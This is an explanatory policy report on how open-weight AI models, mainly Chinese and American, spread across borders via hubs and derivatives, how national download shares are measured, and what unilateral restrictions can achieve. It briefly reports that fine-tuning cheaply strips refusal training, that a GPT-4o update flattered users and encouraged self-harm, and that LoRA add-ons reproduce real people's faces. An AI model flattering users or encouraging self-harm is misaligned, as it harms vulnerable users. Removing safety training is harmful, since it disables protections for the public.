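# How open generative AI models spread across borders, and what one country's restrictions can change

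## What open models are and how they cross borders

Open generative models are language, video and audio systems whose developers publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download, copy and run. Examples include DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen family from China, and Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss from the United States. Most people instead use AI through a website or an app, and the model stays on the provider's computers.

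Governments find downloadable models harder to restrict than models offered as a service. A company can change or shut down a service it runs, but copies of a downloaded model may be on machines in many countries. A unilateral restriction is one that a country adopts without agreement from others. Its effect depends on whether people can get a comparable model elsewhere and on how models spread.

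### What is in the file

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, the developer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of fragments of text, until the outputs are right. The architecture, meaning the order of the operations, takes comparatively little space to write down. Nearly all the expense goes into the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who has the weights, a few configuration files and some free software has the working model without paying any of that.

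With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay with the provider. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider can then monitor usage, limit it, cut off a user, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The provider loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights. Legal restrictions can also make hosted models unavailable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export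 two of its hosted models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Anyone who holds the file can run it offline, without an account that could be cancelled or a log that others could read. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model Burmese or legal drafting, but it can also remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed that training from a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200 of computing. The holder can then pass the file on, altered or not. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI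 Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again.

A small open-weight model can run on a laptop, but Tse and colleagues note that the largest ones take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune, so the worry about their misuse is mostly about well-resourced actors.

### Open-weight and open-source

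Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them all that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that grants four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share the system. For people to exercise those freedoms, the developer has to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight model has to provide only the weights. Most well-known open releases provide no more than that, and some, such as Meta's Llama models, also carry restrictive licences.

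Open weights alone leave foreign users dependent on the original developer or a rival for the next generation of models, because they can run and adapt the model indefinitely but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

### One model's route from Alibaba to Singapore

Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with about 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates each step in how an open model is made and crosses borders. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) reports that the first stage of training for the earlier Qwen3 generation used 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects. A second stage then trains the model to follow instructions.

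Next the developer picks a licence. A vendor's guide, *How to Use Qwen3.6-27B*, dates the model's release to 22 April 2026 and lists its licence as Apache 2.0. This standard software licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially, if they keep the required notices. The copyright permission is worldwide and irrevocable, so Alibaba could not lawfully withdraw it from people who comply. Some licences set more conditions, but a developer has to enforce them through the courts, against users it may not be able to detect.

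Alibaba then uploaded the files to Hugging Face, run by an American company, and to its own ModelScope. Both are hubs, websites that store and distribute models. People in other countries can download the files without going through anything like a customs check. Copies also spread from hub to hub. GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, hosts a copy of the model's 8-bit version, which Qwen, Alibaba's model team, had prepared for Hugging Face.

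"8-bit" refers to quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision so that a model fits on smaller hardware. At the usual sixteen bits per weight, 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Using eight bits halves the file size, and Qwen reports that its 8-bit version performs almost identically to the original. Outsiders have compressed the model much further. In *Qwen3.6-27B-i1-GGUF*, a volunteer who works under the name mradermacher offers it in some two dozen sizes from 7.2 to 22.2 gigabytes. The volunteer describes the smallest, at roughly two bits per weight, as "for the desperate" and recommends a 16.6-gigabyte file at a little under five bits. According to the same page, there are 288 quantised versions of the model. Another conversion, Atomic Chat's *qwen36-27b-GGUF*, "runs fully offline".

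Each of these files is a derivative, a model made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or converting another. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family on its site. People can make these without Alibaba's knowledge. Hugging Face also observes that individuals and small groups who quantise and repackage models now determine much of what ordinary users can run.

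AI Singapore, a national programme funded by Singapore's National Research Foundation, then adapted Qwen3.6-27B for Southeast Asia. The model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the description that accompanies its files, is dated 19 May 2026, 27 days after Alibaba's release. The team used distillation, training the model to imitate the answers of a much larger Qwen model in English and seven regional languages, including Thai, Tamil and Vietnamese. It then merged several models by combining their weights into one. It released the result under the MIT licence, another permissive one. It also warned that it had not aligned the model for safety and that users should do their own safety work, so a user in Jakarta can learn rather little about this version from whatever testing Alibaba did on the original.

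Finally, someone runs the model. AI Singapore tested it on single data-centre chips, where it needed about 51 gigabytes of graphics memory. Its 2025 predecessor, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, could run on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which Computer Weekly calls critical for a region with many small and medium-sized firms. Users without suitable hardware can rent it. AWS's *Qwen3 models are now available fully managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B on Amazon's servers in places including Virginia, Mumbai, Tokyo, Ireland and São Paulo. Customers who use it there are using a Chinese model that an American company hosts and controls.

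AI Singapore has also changed its base model more than once. Its 2025 model moved the national programme off Meta's model family, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection includes versions built on Google's Gemma and on Apertus, a Swiss model. AI Singapore owns the regional data and the tests and keeps them when it switches, so it can replace the base model.

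### Where a government can act

Along this route, a government can act on the developer that releases the model, the hub or cloud company that hosts it, the person or organization that uses it, and the supply of chips.

- A rule on developers can stop or postpone a release by any organisation within the government's jurisdiction, but it cannot touch a comparable model from abroad or weights that are already public.
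- A rule on hubs and cloud companies can remove the easiest download and the rented computers, but foreign hubs and saved copies stay out of its reach.
- A rule on users can bind ministries, contractors and firms that have auditors, and it can do very little about a private person who runs the file offline at home.
- A rule on chips can make it dearer to train new models abroad and to serve the largest ones, though it cannot stop a small model from running on hardware that people already own.

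Sources disagree about how much the second kind of rule can do. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. This is a fair point about very large models, which few people can run without renting computers. It is much weaker for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which is also on Chinese hubs and can run on a good desktop computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, that removing a model from the hubs is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted.

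The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, argues that the US government has ample room to decline to buy particular AI products and to keep advanced chips from prohibited entities without barring private companies from running public weights. Of the four, chip controls have the longest record. The United States imposed unilateral controls on the most powerful training chips in October 2022, and three years later Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used around the world, including in the United States. The controls therefore did not keep China out of the field. It is harder to tell whether they slowed it, because nobody observed what the same laboratories would have built with unlimited chips.

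### Delay, substitution and displacement

A restriction at any of these points can have three effects, which public debate tends to conflate. The sections below assess each restriction against all three.

Delay is the extra time before a given capability can be downloaded anywhere. Suppose a company in country A has a voice-cloning model ready in March, and a new law holds up the release until September. If nobody else has anything comparable, the delay is six months. If a laboratory in country B publishes an equally good model in May, the delay is two months, however strict the law in A. In general

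delay = min(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *t*₀

where *t*₀ is the date on which the capability would have become downloadable without the restriction, *t*₁ the date on which the restricted developer may release it, and *t*₂ the date of the first comparable release from elsewhere. Export lawyers call the existence of a comparable product beyond a control's reach foreign availability, and here it does most of the work.

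The restriction may itself affect *t*₂. Many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI, so a rule that kept Llama unpublished might have slowed these competitors too, or it might have spurred them to fill the gap.

Substitution happens when a restriction on one model leads users to switch to a model from another country. Suppose country A forbids its public hospitals to use a transcription model from country B, and the hospitals install one from country C. Doctors dictate their notes as before, but the software's origin has changed. That may have been the restriction's whole purpose, or it may have left A dependent on a supplier it trusts no more than B. Substitution is complete and delay is zero, because the model from B remains on the hubs for everyone else.

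Displacement happens when a restriction causes developers or investment to move to another country. For example, a ten-person company in country A wants to publish video models but finds that each release would need a licence, so it sets up its headquarters in country C. Its next model still appears on the same hub at about the same time, but its country of origin is now C, and A no longer has authority over the release.

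## Where open language models come from

Recent counts consistently show that Chinese developers have overtaken American ones as the largest national source of open-model downloads, but the margin varies widely. China's share is 17% in the most detailed study, 41% to 44% in other figures from the same website, and above 70% in one measure of how much text people process with open models. Most of the variation comes from which models and downloads the analysts include and how they assign a country to a copy.

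### One download per user per day

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records, which outsiders do not normally see. Four of its nine authors work at the company. The study covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025.

Raw download counts are a poor measure of popularity because much of the traffic is automated. A company's server, for example, may download the same file every time it restarts. The team therefore counted at most one download per user per day. They also excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

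Automated downloads also make models from before 2023 look far more popular than they are. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, fetches a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test new code, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To exclude such downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. A later revision also tests other limits. With no limit, early models such as BERT account for many of the downloads in later years. The same trends appear more sharply with a six-month limit.

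For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%, the first time China had led. Most of China's share came from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which together had 14% of downloads. Britain had 3.6%, India 3.4% and France 1.0%. Over the whole period since 2020, the United States has 27.5% and China 6.3%.

In that last year, 57.6% of downloads were not assigned to any country. Models from individuals without a stated organisation had 33.8%, and those from international or online groups had 23.8%. The team took an organisation's headquarters as its origin and, to protect individuals' privacy, did not guess where they live. A lead of 1.3 points is small compared with the unassigned share.

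### Who gets the credit for a copy

Many of the uploads with no assigned country are copies of models that have one. The account with the most downloads that year, lmstudio-community (16.4%), repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. Another repackager, comfy, had 5.4%, and one of the year's most popular files is a repackaged version of the Chinese video model Wan 2.1. The country shares above therefore seem to be based on who uploaded each file.

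In other parts of the study, Longpre and colleagues use a different rule, which they call recursive model attribution. They follow the link from each model to its listed parent, then to that model's parent, until the chain ends, and credit the download to the maker of the last model. For the versions of Qwen3.6-27B described in the previous section, if the uploader gets the credit, a download of mradermacher's compressed file counts for an unaffiliated individual, and a download of AI Singapore's adaptation counts for Singapore. Under the recursive rule, both downloads count for Alibaba and China. If a model has several parents, as merged models do, the first one listed gets all the credit. If the uploader never named a parent, the uploader keeps the credit.

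A country's share can depend heavily on the rule for assigning credit. Germany is a prominent contributor in 2025 when credit passes to the base model, but it has only 0.4% in the ranking for the year to August. The difference is probably because many image models descend from Stable Diffusion, which partly came out of a research group in Munich.

Both rules are useful. A government can look at who made the base model to learn who could withhold the next generation of models, and at uploaders to learn which accounts a hub would have to remove.

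### From 17% to 44%

In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that year ran from February 2025 to February 2026, and American models accounted for 36.5% of downloads. Some months earlier, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported shares of 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. It cited Longpre and colleagues, but their paper gives China's share as 17.1%.

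The Decoder's figures cannot come from the records behind the paper, which cover 2.2 billion downloads over five years. The Decoder reports 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models for 2025 alone, and its percentages imply about 6.1 billion downloads worldwide. The figures almost certainly come from the live dashboard that accompanies the study. According to the data page for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the dashboard's weekly records begin in February 2025, and one of its files covers only each model's first year. Longpre and colleagues note that the dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, whereas the paper removes repeat downloads, and that the dashboard's results are "slightly different". The difference here is larger than that description suggests, at 27 percentage points. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the same dashboard and found that Chinese models accounted for over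 45% of the year's downloads of recent models.

Counting repeat downloads probably favours China because automated systems tend to load small models straight from the developer's account, and Qwen publishes many of them. Someone who runs a repackaged copy on a laptop downloads it once. Counting repeats therefore raises the official accounts' share relative to the repackagers', and the share for uploads without a country falls from 57.6% to 21.1%. The dates also affect the comparison, because the paper's final year starts in August 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, while the later counts include autumn 2025, when the Chinese lead was growing.

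The 41% is harder to trace. Without the downloads that have no assigned country, China has 40% of downloads in the final year of Longpre and colleagues' data and the United States has 37%, very close to Hugging Face's figures. The match may be a coincidence, because the periods differ, or Hugging Face may have credited copies to the country of the base model. It labelled popular derivatives that way in a chart of new models in *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. Either way, 41% is not the share of all downloads that a visitor to the site would attribute to Chinese accounts.

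### Counting only language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out most of what is on the hub. It excludes image generators, as well as embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search or sort it. Lambert also runs the ATOM Project, which argues for more American open models, so he has a reason to stress the gap with China. But the list of models is public, and anyone can check it.

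This exclusion greatly affects the totals. *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* (Hugging Face, August 2026) reports that users and their software downloaded one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That is more downloads than all the Chinese language models in *The ATOM Report* combined received in over two years.

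By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. A year earlier, the totals were 97 million, 177 million and 65 million, so China had about 62% of the downloads within that year, the United States 32% and Europe 6%. China's total passed that of the United States in late July 2025. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model file as a download, with no limit per user and no time window, though they filtered out sudden spikes in the older data.

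Lambert and Brand assign models to only three regions, based on where the releasing organisation has its headquarters, so these percentages leave out South Korea and do not show repackagers as a group. Even the location of a headquarters can be a matter of judgement. They list Hugging Face's own SmolLM models as European, although the company is American.

China's lead also comes largely from one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Without Qwen, China would have a little over 200 million, far behind the United States and not much ahead of Europe. Lambert describes adoption of newer Chinese entrants such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. A restriction on Alibaba, or a change in its release policy, would therefore affect far more users than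 if downloads were spread evenly across Chinese laboratories.

Derivatives show a similar pattern. Lambert and Brand grouped fine-tuned models by the parent model that uploaders named, excluding files that only convert a model for local use. The share of new derivatives with a Chinese base rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, when Qwen alone had 69%. Europe's share had reached 58% in January 2024, almost entirely because of the French company Mistral, but was down to 4% by February 2026. Fine-tuning a model takes work, so a derivative is better evidence of dependence than a download. The figures still rely on uploaders naming the parent, and Lambert and Brand found that spam had distorted at least one month.

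Small models dominate all of these totals, since about three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is model *m*'s total downloads *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest total among models in the same size class *b* at the same age. Among models with 1 to 5 billion weights, the tenth-highest total after 30 days is about 500,000. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million by then, so its score was 4.8.

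A company that wants a larger model, of about 120 billion weights, has popular Western options, even though most downloads worldwide are of Qwen. Among American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 11 after 60 days. Among all models with 100 to 250 billion weights, the five with the most downloads by May 2026 were gpt-oss-120b and four from Mistral, and the first Chinese model came sixth. In the class above, DeepSeek V3.2 never reached a score of 1, but GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 20 after a month.

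### Tokens on OpenRouter

A download shows only that somebody fetched a file, not how much they used the model. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly counts of the text that open models processed, measured in tokens. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

That is the most lopsided of the national shares, but it isn't a share of all use, because OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten open models with the most tokens each month. Such a list favors a company with one very popular model and may leave out a company whose users are spread over twenty. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but the zero could mean only that no Llama model was in the top ten.

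OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it because it covers a limited range of models and users, and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get from other providers. If a firm runs Llama on its own servers, or rents it directly from a large cloud company, that use does not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

A single release can also change the totals sharply. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens, though this rise barely showed in the downloads. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. These swings show how quickly OpenRouter's users change models when a better or cheaper one appears. Most only have to change a setting, so they can probably switch much faster than a hospital or a bank.

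The table compares the national shares. Lambert and Brand's download shares are calculated from their totals for March 2025 and March 2026.

| Source | What it covers | Repeat downloads | China | United States | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds, year to August 2025 | One per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | 41% | 36.5% | Not stated |
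| The Decoder | Models in their first year, 2025 | Included | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Lambert and Brand, downloads | About 1,500 language models, year to March 2026 | Included | 62% | 32% | Left out |
| Lambert and Brand, OpenRouter | Tokens for the top ten open models, January 2026 | Does not apply | 72.7% | Not stated | Left out |

Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures correlate strongly and point the same way. They are right about the direction, and the agreement between such different measures is the best reason to believe that China leads. However, this agreement does not show which of the percentages is most accurate.

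### What a download count leaves out

Hugging Face's download counts don't measure active use, which is their most obvious gap. Automated tests and bots inflate the counts, especially for small models, and since 2026 coding agents have also been fetching files from Hugging Face directly. The counts can understate use as well, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees for years. Cloud providers keep their own copies, so Hugging Face may not record a download when a customer in Mumbai uses Qwen through Amazon. The counts exclude downloads from ModelScope.

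These private copies may matter more as businesses adopt the models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that more companies were becoming receptive to Chinese open models as the gap with closed American ones narrowed. An American bank that runs such a model behind its firewall might add only a handful of downloads to the count for Chinese models. Open models are also only part of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

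National shares show where models come from, not what people in a particular country use, because the public counts do not include the downloader's location. Hugging Face, which has some location data of its own, observes that people typically use models most in the region that produced them. If so, the worldwide Chinese share includes many users in China, and the share in France or Brazil could be much lower. Predicting how many users a ban would affect requires the share in the country imposing it, and the global 41% is a poor substitute.

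The download history from Longpre and colleagues includes only models that were still public when they collected the data. If a developer or a court had taken a model down before then, its past downloads are missing too, a gap that matters particularly for studying restrictions.

Counting models instead of downloads gives a different result. The European Open Source AI Index, which classifies open models by country of origin, finds that the United States and China dominate closed models, while open ones look more like a large international collaboration. That fairly describes who publishes models, but it is a poor guide to what people use, because 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of the downloads.

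### Releases in 2026

China's lead among the largest open models widened during 2026. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's summer report, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than any American one in almost every month from January to July. The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. theCUBE Research reports that the largest American releases had fewer than 130 billion in five of those seven months.

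Larger models are not necessarily better, as theCUBE Research also points out. Most of these very large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Models with more than 100 billion weights account for only 1% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, while models with fewer than 1 billion account for 83%. But the largest models are closest in capability to the best closed models, and they are the most likely target of a rule about dangerous capabilities.

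Hugging Face's summer report also found that most American releases above 100 billion weights were built on Chinese models. They count as American under the uploader rule and as Chinese under the recursive rule. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the American companies behind these releases would need another base for their next models. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new open models in the first months of 2026, and both have a commercial reason to keep supplying open models, which help show off their chips.

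The American shortage had exceptions. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of releases between mid-June and mid-July, lists Inkling, a model with 952 billion weights from the American start-up Thinking Machines. The coding company Poolside released Laguna-S-2.1, which has 118 billion weights, activates 8 billion per token and fits on a small Nvidia desktop computer. According to Interconnects, Poolside trained the model from scratch instead of adapting someone else's, and it was the company's third notable release in three months.

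Europe's position is weaker than its early start would suggest. Mistral's older models still have large download totals, but by spring 2026 OpenAI's few open models had overtaken Mistral's entire catalogue in monthly downloads. Switzerland has the publicly funded Apertus models.

South Korea may become a significant supplier that the three-region totals do not capture. In 2025 its government chose five organisations to build competitive domestic models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026. One of the five, Upstage, has since released *Solar Open2 250B*, which has 250 billion weights and activates 15 billion of them per token.

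In August 2026 Interconnects, the publication behind *The ATOM Report*, launched a dashboard that shows downloads and derivatives by country and organisation and updates daily (*Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*). It uses the same Hugging Face data, so it will show a change of supplier quickly but a change among private users late or not at all.

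## Where open video and audio models come from

Video generators accounted for 1.8% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, audio models for 9.2%, and text generators for 20.3%, according to Longpre and colleagues. These shares come from a sample of the 200 most downloaded models each week, which covers about half of all downloads. Video's share rose from 0.8% in 2024, while audio's barely changed.

One video generator, a repackaged copy of Alibaba's Wan 2.1, was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025, with 1.2% of downloads of all models created in that period. The makers of ComfyUI, a free program for running image and video generators on one's own computer, uploaded the copy through their account, comfy.

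### Video generators

In February 2025, Alibaba released four versions of Wan 2.1, each with 1.3 billion or 14 billion parameters, on Hugging Face and ModelScope (Alibaba, 2025). Wan 2.2 followed in July, and Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production* (2025) describes it as the first open video generator with a mixture-of-experts design. Both are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the newsletter AI Central reports over 30 million combined downloads. The European Open Source AI Index found no explicit description of Wan 2.2's training data, so the model is open-weight but not open-source.

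In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for every general-purpose open video model family on Hugging Face with more than 10,000 downloads in the month to 8 October 2025, and identified ten. Five are Chinese: Wan, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Z.ai's CogVideoX, and two from ByteDance. Britain's Stability AI made two, the American companies Nvidia and Genmo made one each, and Lightricks in Israel made LTX-Video.

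Use is less evenly spread. Kamachee and colleagues searched for each family's name on Civitai, an American site where people share adapted models, and on an archive of that site. Wan had 41% of the non-sexual results and HunyuanVideo 24%. The five Chinese families together had 71% of the non-sexual results and 83% of the sexual ones. Search hits are a crude measure, and Genmo's Mochi 1 may have had 14% of the non-sexual results partly because "mochi" is also a common word. But Wan's lead is too large for that sort of error to explain.

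The ranking changed in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows people two clips made from the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo scores, the system used for chess players, in which a model that leads by *d* points should win this share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

MiniMax H3 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks open models that turn text into video with sound, with 1159 points. The Chinese company MiniMax released it in July 2026. Pika's H3 Flex has 1124 points, and the best version of Lightricks' LTX-2.5 has 939. The 220-point gap between H3 and LTX-2.5 means voters should prefer H3 about 78% of the time. Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 was more than 280 points below H3 on Video Arena, another ranking based on votes, according to 0dev's *MiniMax-H3 Claims #1 Open Model Spot on Video Arena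 Leaderboard*.

Pika is American, but it built its model by training H3 further, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). So the best American model on this list is built on a Chinese one, as are most of the largest American language models. Nvidia still develops its own models. It released Cosmos 3 in November 2026, but gen-ai.news' *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026) describes it as a simulator for training robots and self-driving cars. Few people would choose it for making films.

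### Speech and music

Speech generation has more suppliers. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models that speak ten languages and copy a voice from three seconds of audio. Alibaba released them under Apache 2.0. Microsoft released VibeVoice in August 2025 and later withdrew part of it, but its technical report was still among the trending papers in *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026). Praas and colleagues name a user called Hexgrad among the creators of heavily adopted models. Hexgrad's best-known model, Kokoro, has just 82 million weights.

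*RVCBench* (2026) tests how well voice-cloning models hold up under different conditions. With clean recordings, Higgs, from the American company Boson AI, scored 0.59 for similarity to the real speaker, and MOSS-TTS v1.5, from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, scored 0.58, a difference within the margins of error. Another model, dots.tts, scored highest at 0.65. No country has a clear lead in quality here, and users would still have close substitutes if one country's models were banned.

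OpenAI's Whisper is the standard open model for speech recognition. Longpre and colleagues found that interest in it grew strongly between late 2022 and early 2024. Across their whole sample, models that take audio as input had about 7% of downloads and models that produce audio had about 3%, so speech recognition is probably a larger use than audio generation. Newer alternatives to Whisper include Parakeet from Nvidia and Voxtral from the French company Mistral.

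The evidence on music is limited because Longpre and colleagues do not separate it from other audio. The best-known open song generators of 2025, ACE-Step and YuE, came from China and Hong Kong. In July 2026, Alibaba described a much larger song generator, WanSong, with about 25 billion weights. According to *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, a post by a Hugging Face user, Alibaba had published only the paper, not the weights.

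The table lists leading open models for each use, with sizes in billions of weights.

| Use | Model | Developer | Country | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | MiniMax H3, July 2026 | MiniMax | China | 33 | Own, with regional limits |
| Video | Wan 2.2, July 2025 | Alibaba | China | 5, or 14 active | Apache 2.0 |
| Video | HunyuanVideo 1.5, November 2025 | Tencent | China | 8.3 | Own |
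| Video | LTX-2, January 2026 | Lightricks | Israel | 19 | Own |
| Speech generation | Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | Alibaba | China | 0.6 and 1.7 | Apache 2.0 |
| Speech generation | VibeVoice, August 2025 | Microsoft | United States | 1.5 | MIT |
| Speech generation | Kokoro, January 2025 | Hexgrad | Individual | 0.08 | Apache 2.0 |
| Speech recognition | Whisper, 2022 | OpenAI | United States | Up to 1.55 | MIT |
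| Speech recognition | Voxtral, July 2025 | Mistral | France | 3 and 24 | Apache 2.0 |
| Speech recognition | Parakeet, May 2025 | Nvidia | United States | 0.6 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Music | ACE-Step, May 2025 | ACE Studio and StepFun | China | 3.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Music | YuE, January 2025 | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and partners | Hong Kong | 7 | Apache 2.0 |

### Why one graphics card is often enough

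The largest Chinese language models of 2026 have over twenty times as many weights as H3. The smallest release in *Four weeks of open weights* is a voice model with 556 million weights.

Speech models can be small because speech can be encoded in few tokens. One version of Qwen3-TTS uses 200 tokens for each second of speech (12.5 frames of 16 tokens). A model that reads text aloud also needs far less knowledge of the world than one that answers questions.

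Most video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps, processing the whole clip at each step. This makes them slow, but their weights can still fit on a gaming computer. The smallest Wan 2.1 model needs 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to *Wan* (Alibaba's Wan Team, 2025). The page for *Wan* on PyPI, an index of software packages, lists a Wan 2.2 version with 5 billion weights that runs on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. H3 would take up about 17 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so that card could hold it too.

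Because open video and audio models are small, controls on chips or cloud computers affect their use less than the use of the largest language models. Their small size also lets a university group or a single person build a competitive speech model, which helps explain why speech models have so many suppliers. For video, though, small size has mainly increased the number of people who adapt models, and most of them start from a few Chinese ones.

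Open video models may not stay small. In November 2026 the Chinese start-up Sand.ai announced MAGI-2, which has 480 billion weights. Few people could run a model that large at home. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that MAGI-2 entered Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking in first place, ahead of all the closed models, and that Sand.ai planned to publish the weights as soon as possible. In August Sand.ai had released a preview version with 114 billion weights, which ranked second to H3 among open models on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

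### Add-on files for faces, voices and styles

People who want a language model to do something new usually fine-tune it or write a better prompt. People who want an image or video generator to draw a particular face, or to work in a particular style, usually download a small extra file for it. Most of these files use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A generator's weights are arranged in large tables, and fine-tuning would normally change every number in them. With LoRA, the original table *W* stays as it is, and training produces two thin tables, *A* and *B*, whose product the software adds to it:

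*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* and *B* have a rank of 16, meaning their narrow side is 16 numbers wide, they hold 131,072 together, less than 1% as many. A LoRA file is therefore quick to train and easy to share, but it works only with the model family it was made for.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted add-ons that reproduce real people. On Civitai they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA files. Some subjects were little known, including a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled by hand about 15,000 variants of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found 2,083 that targeted identifiable people, 96% of them women.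 Tutorials and model descriptions suggest that 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes are enough to make such a model.

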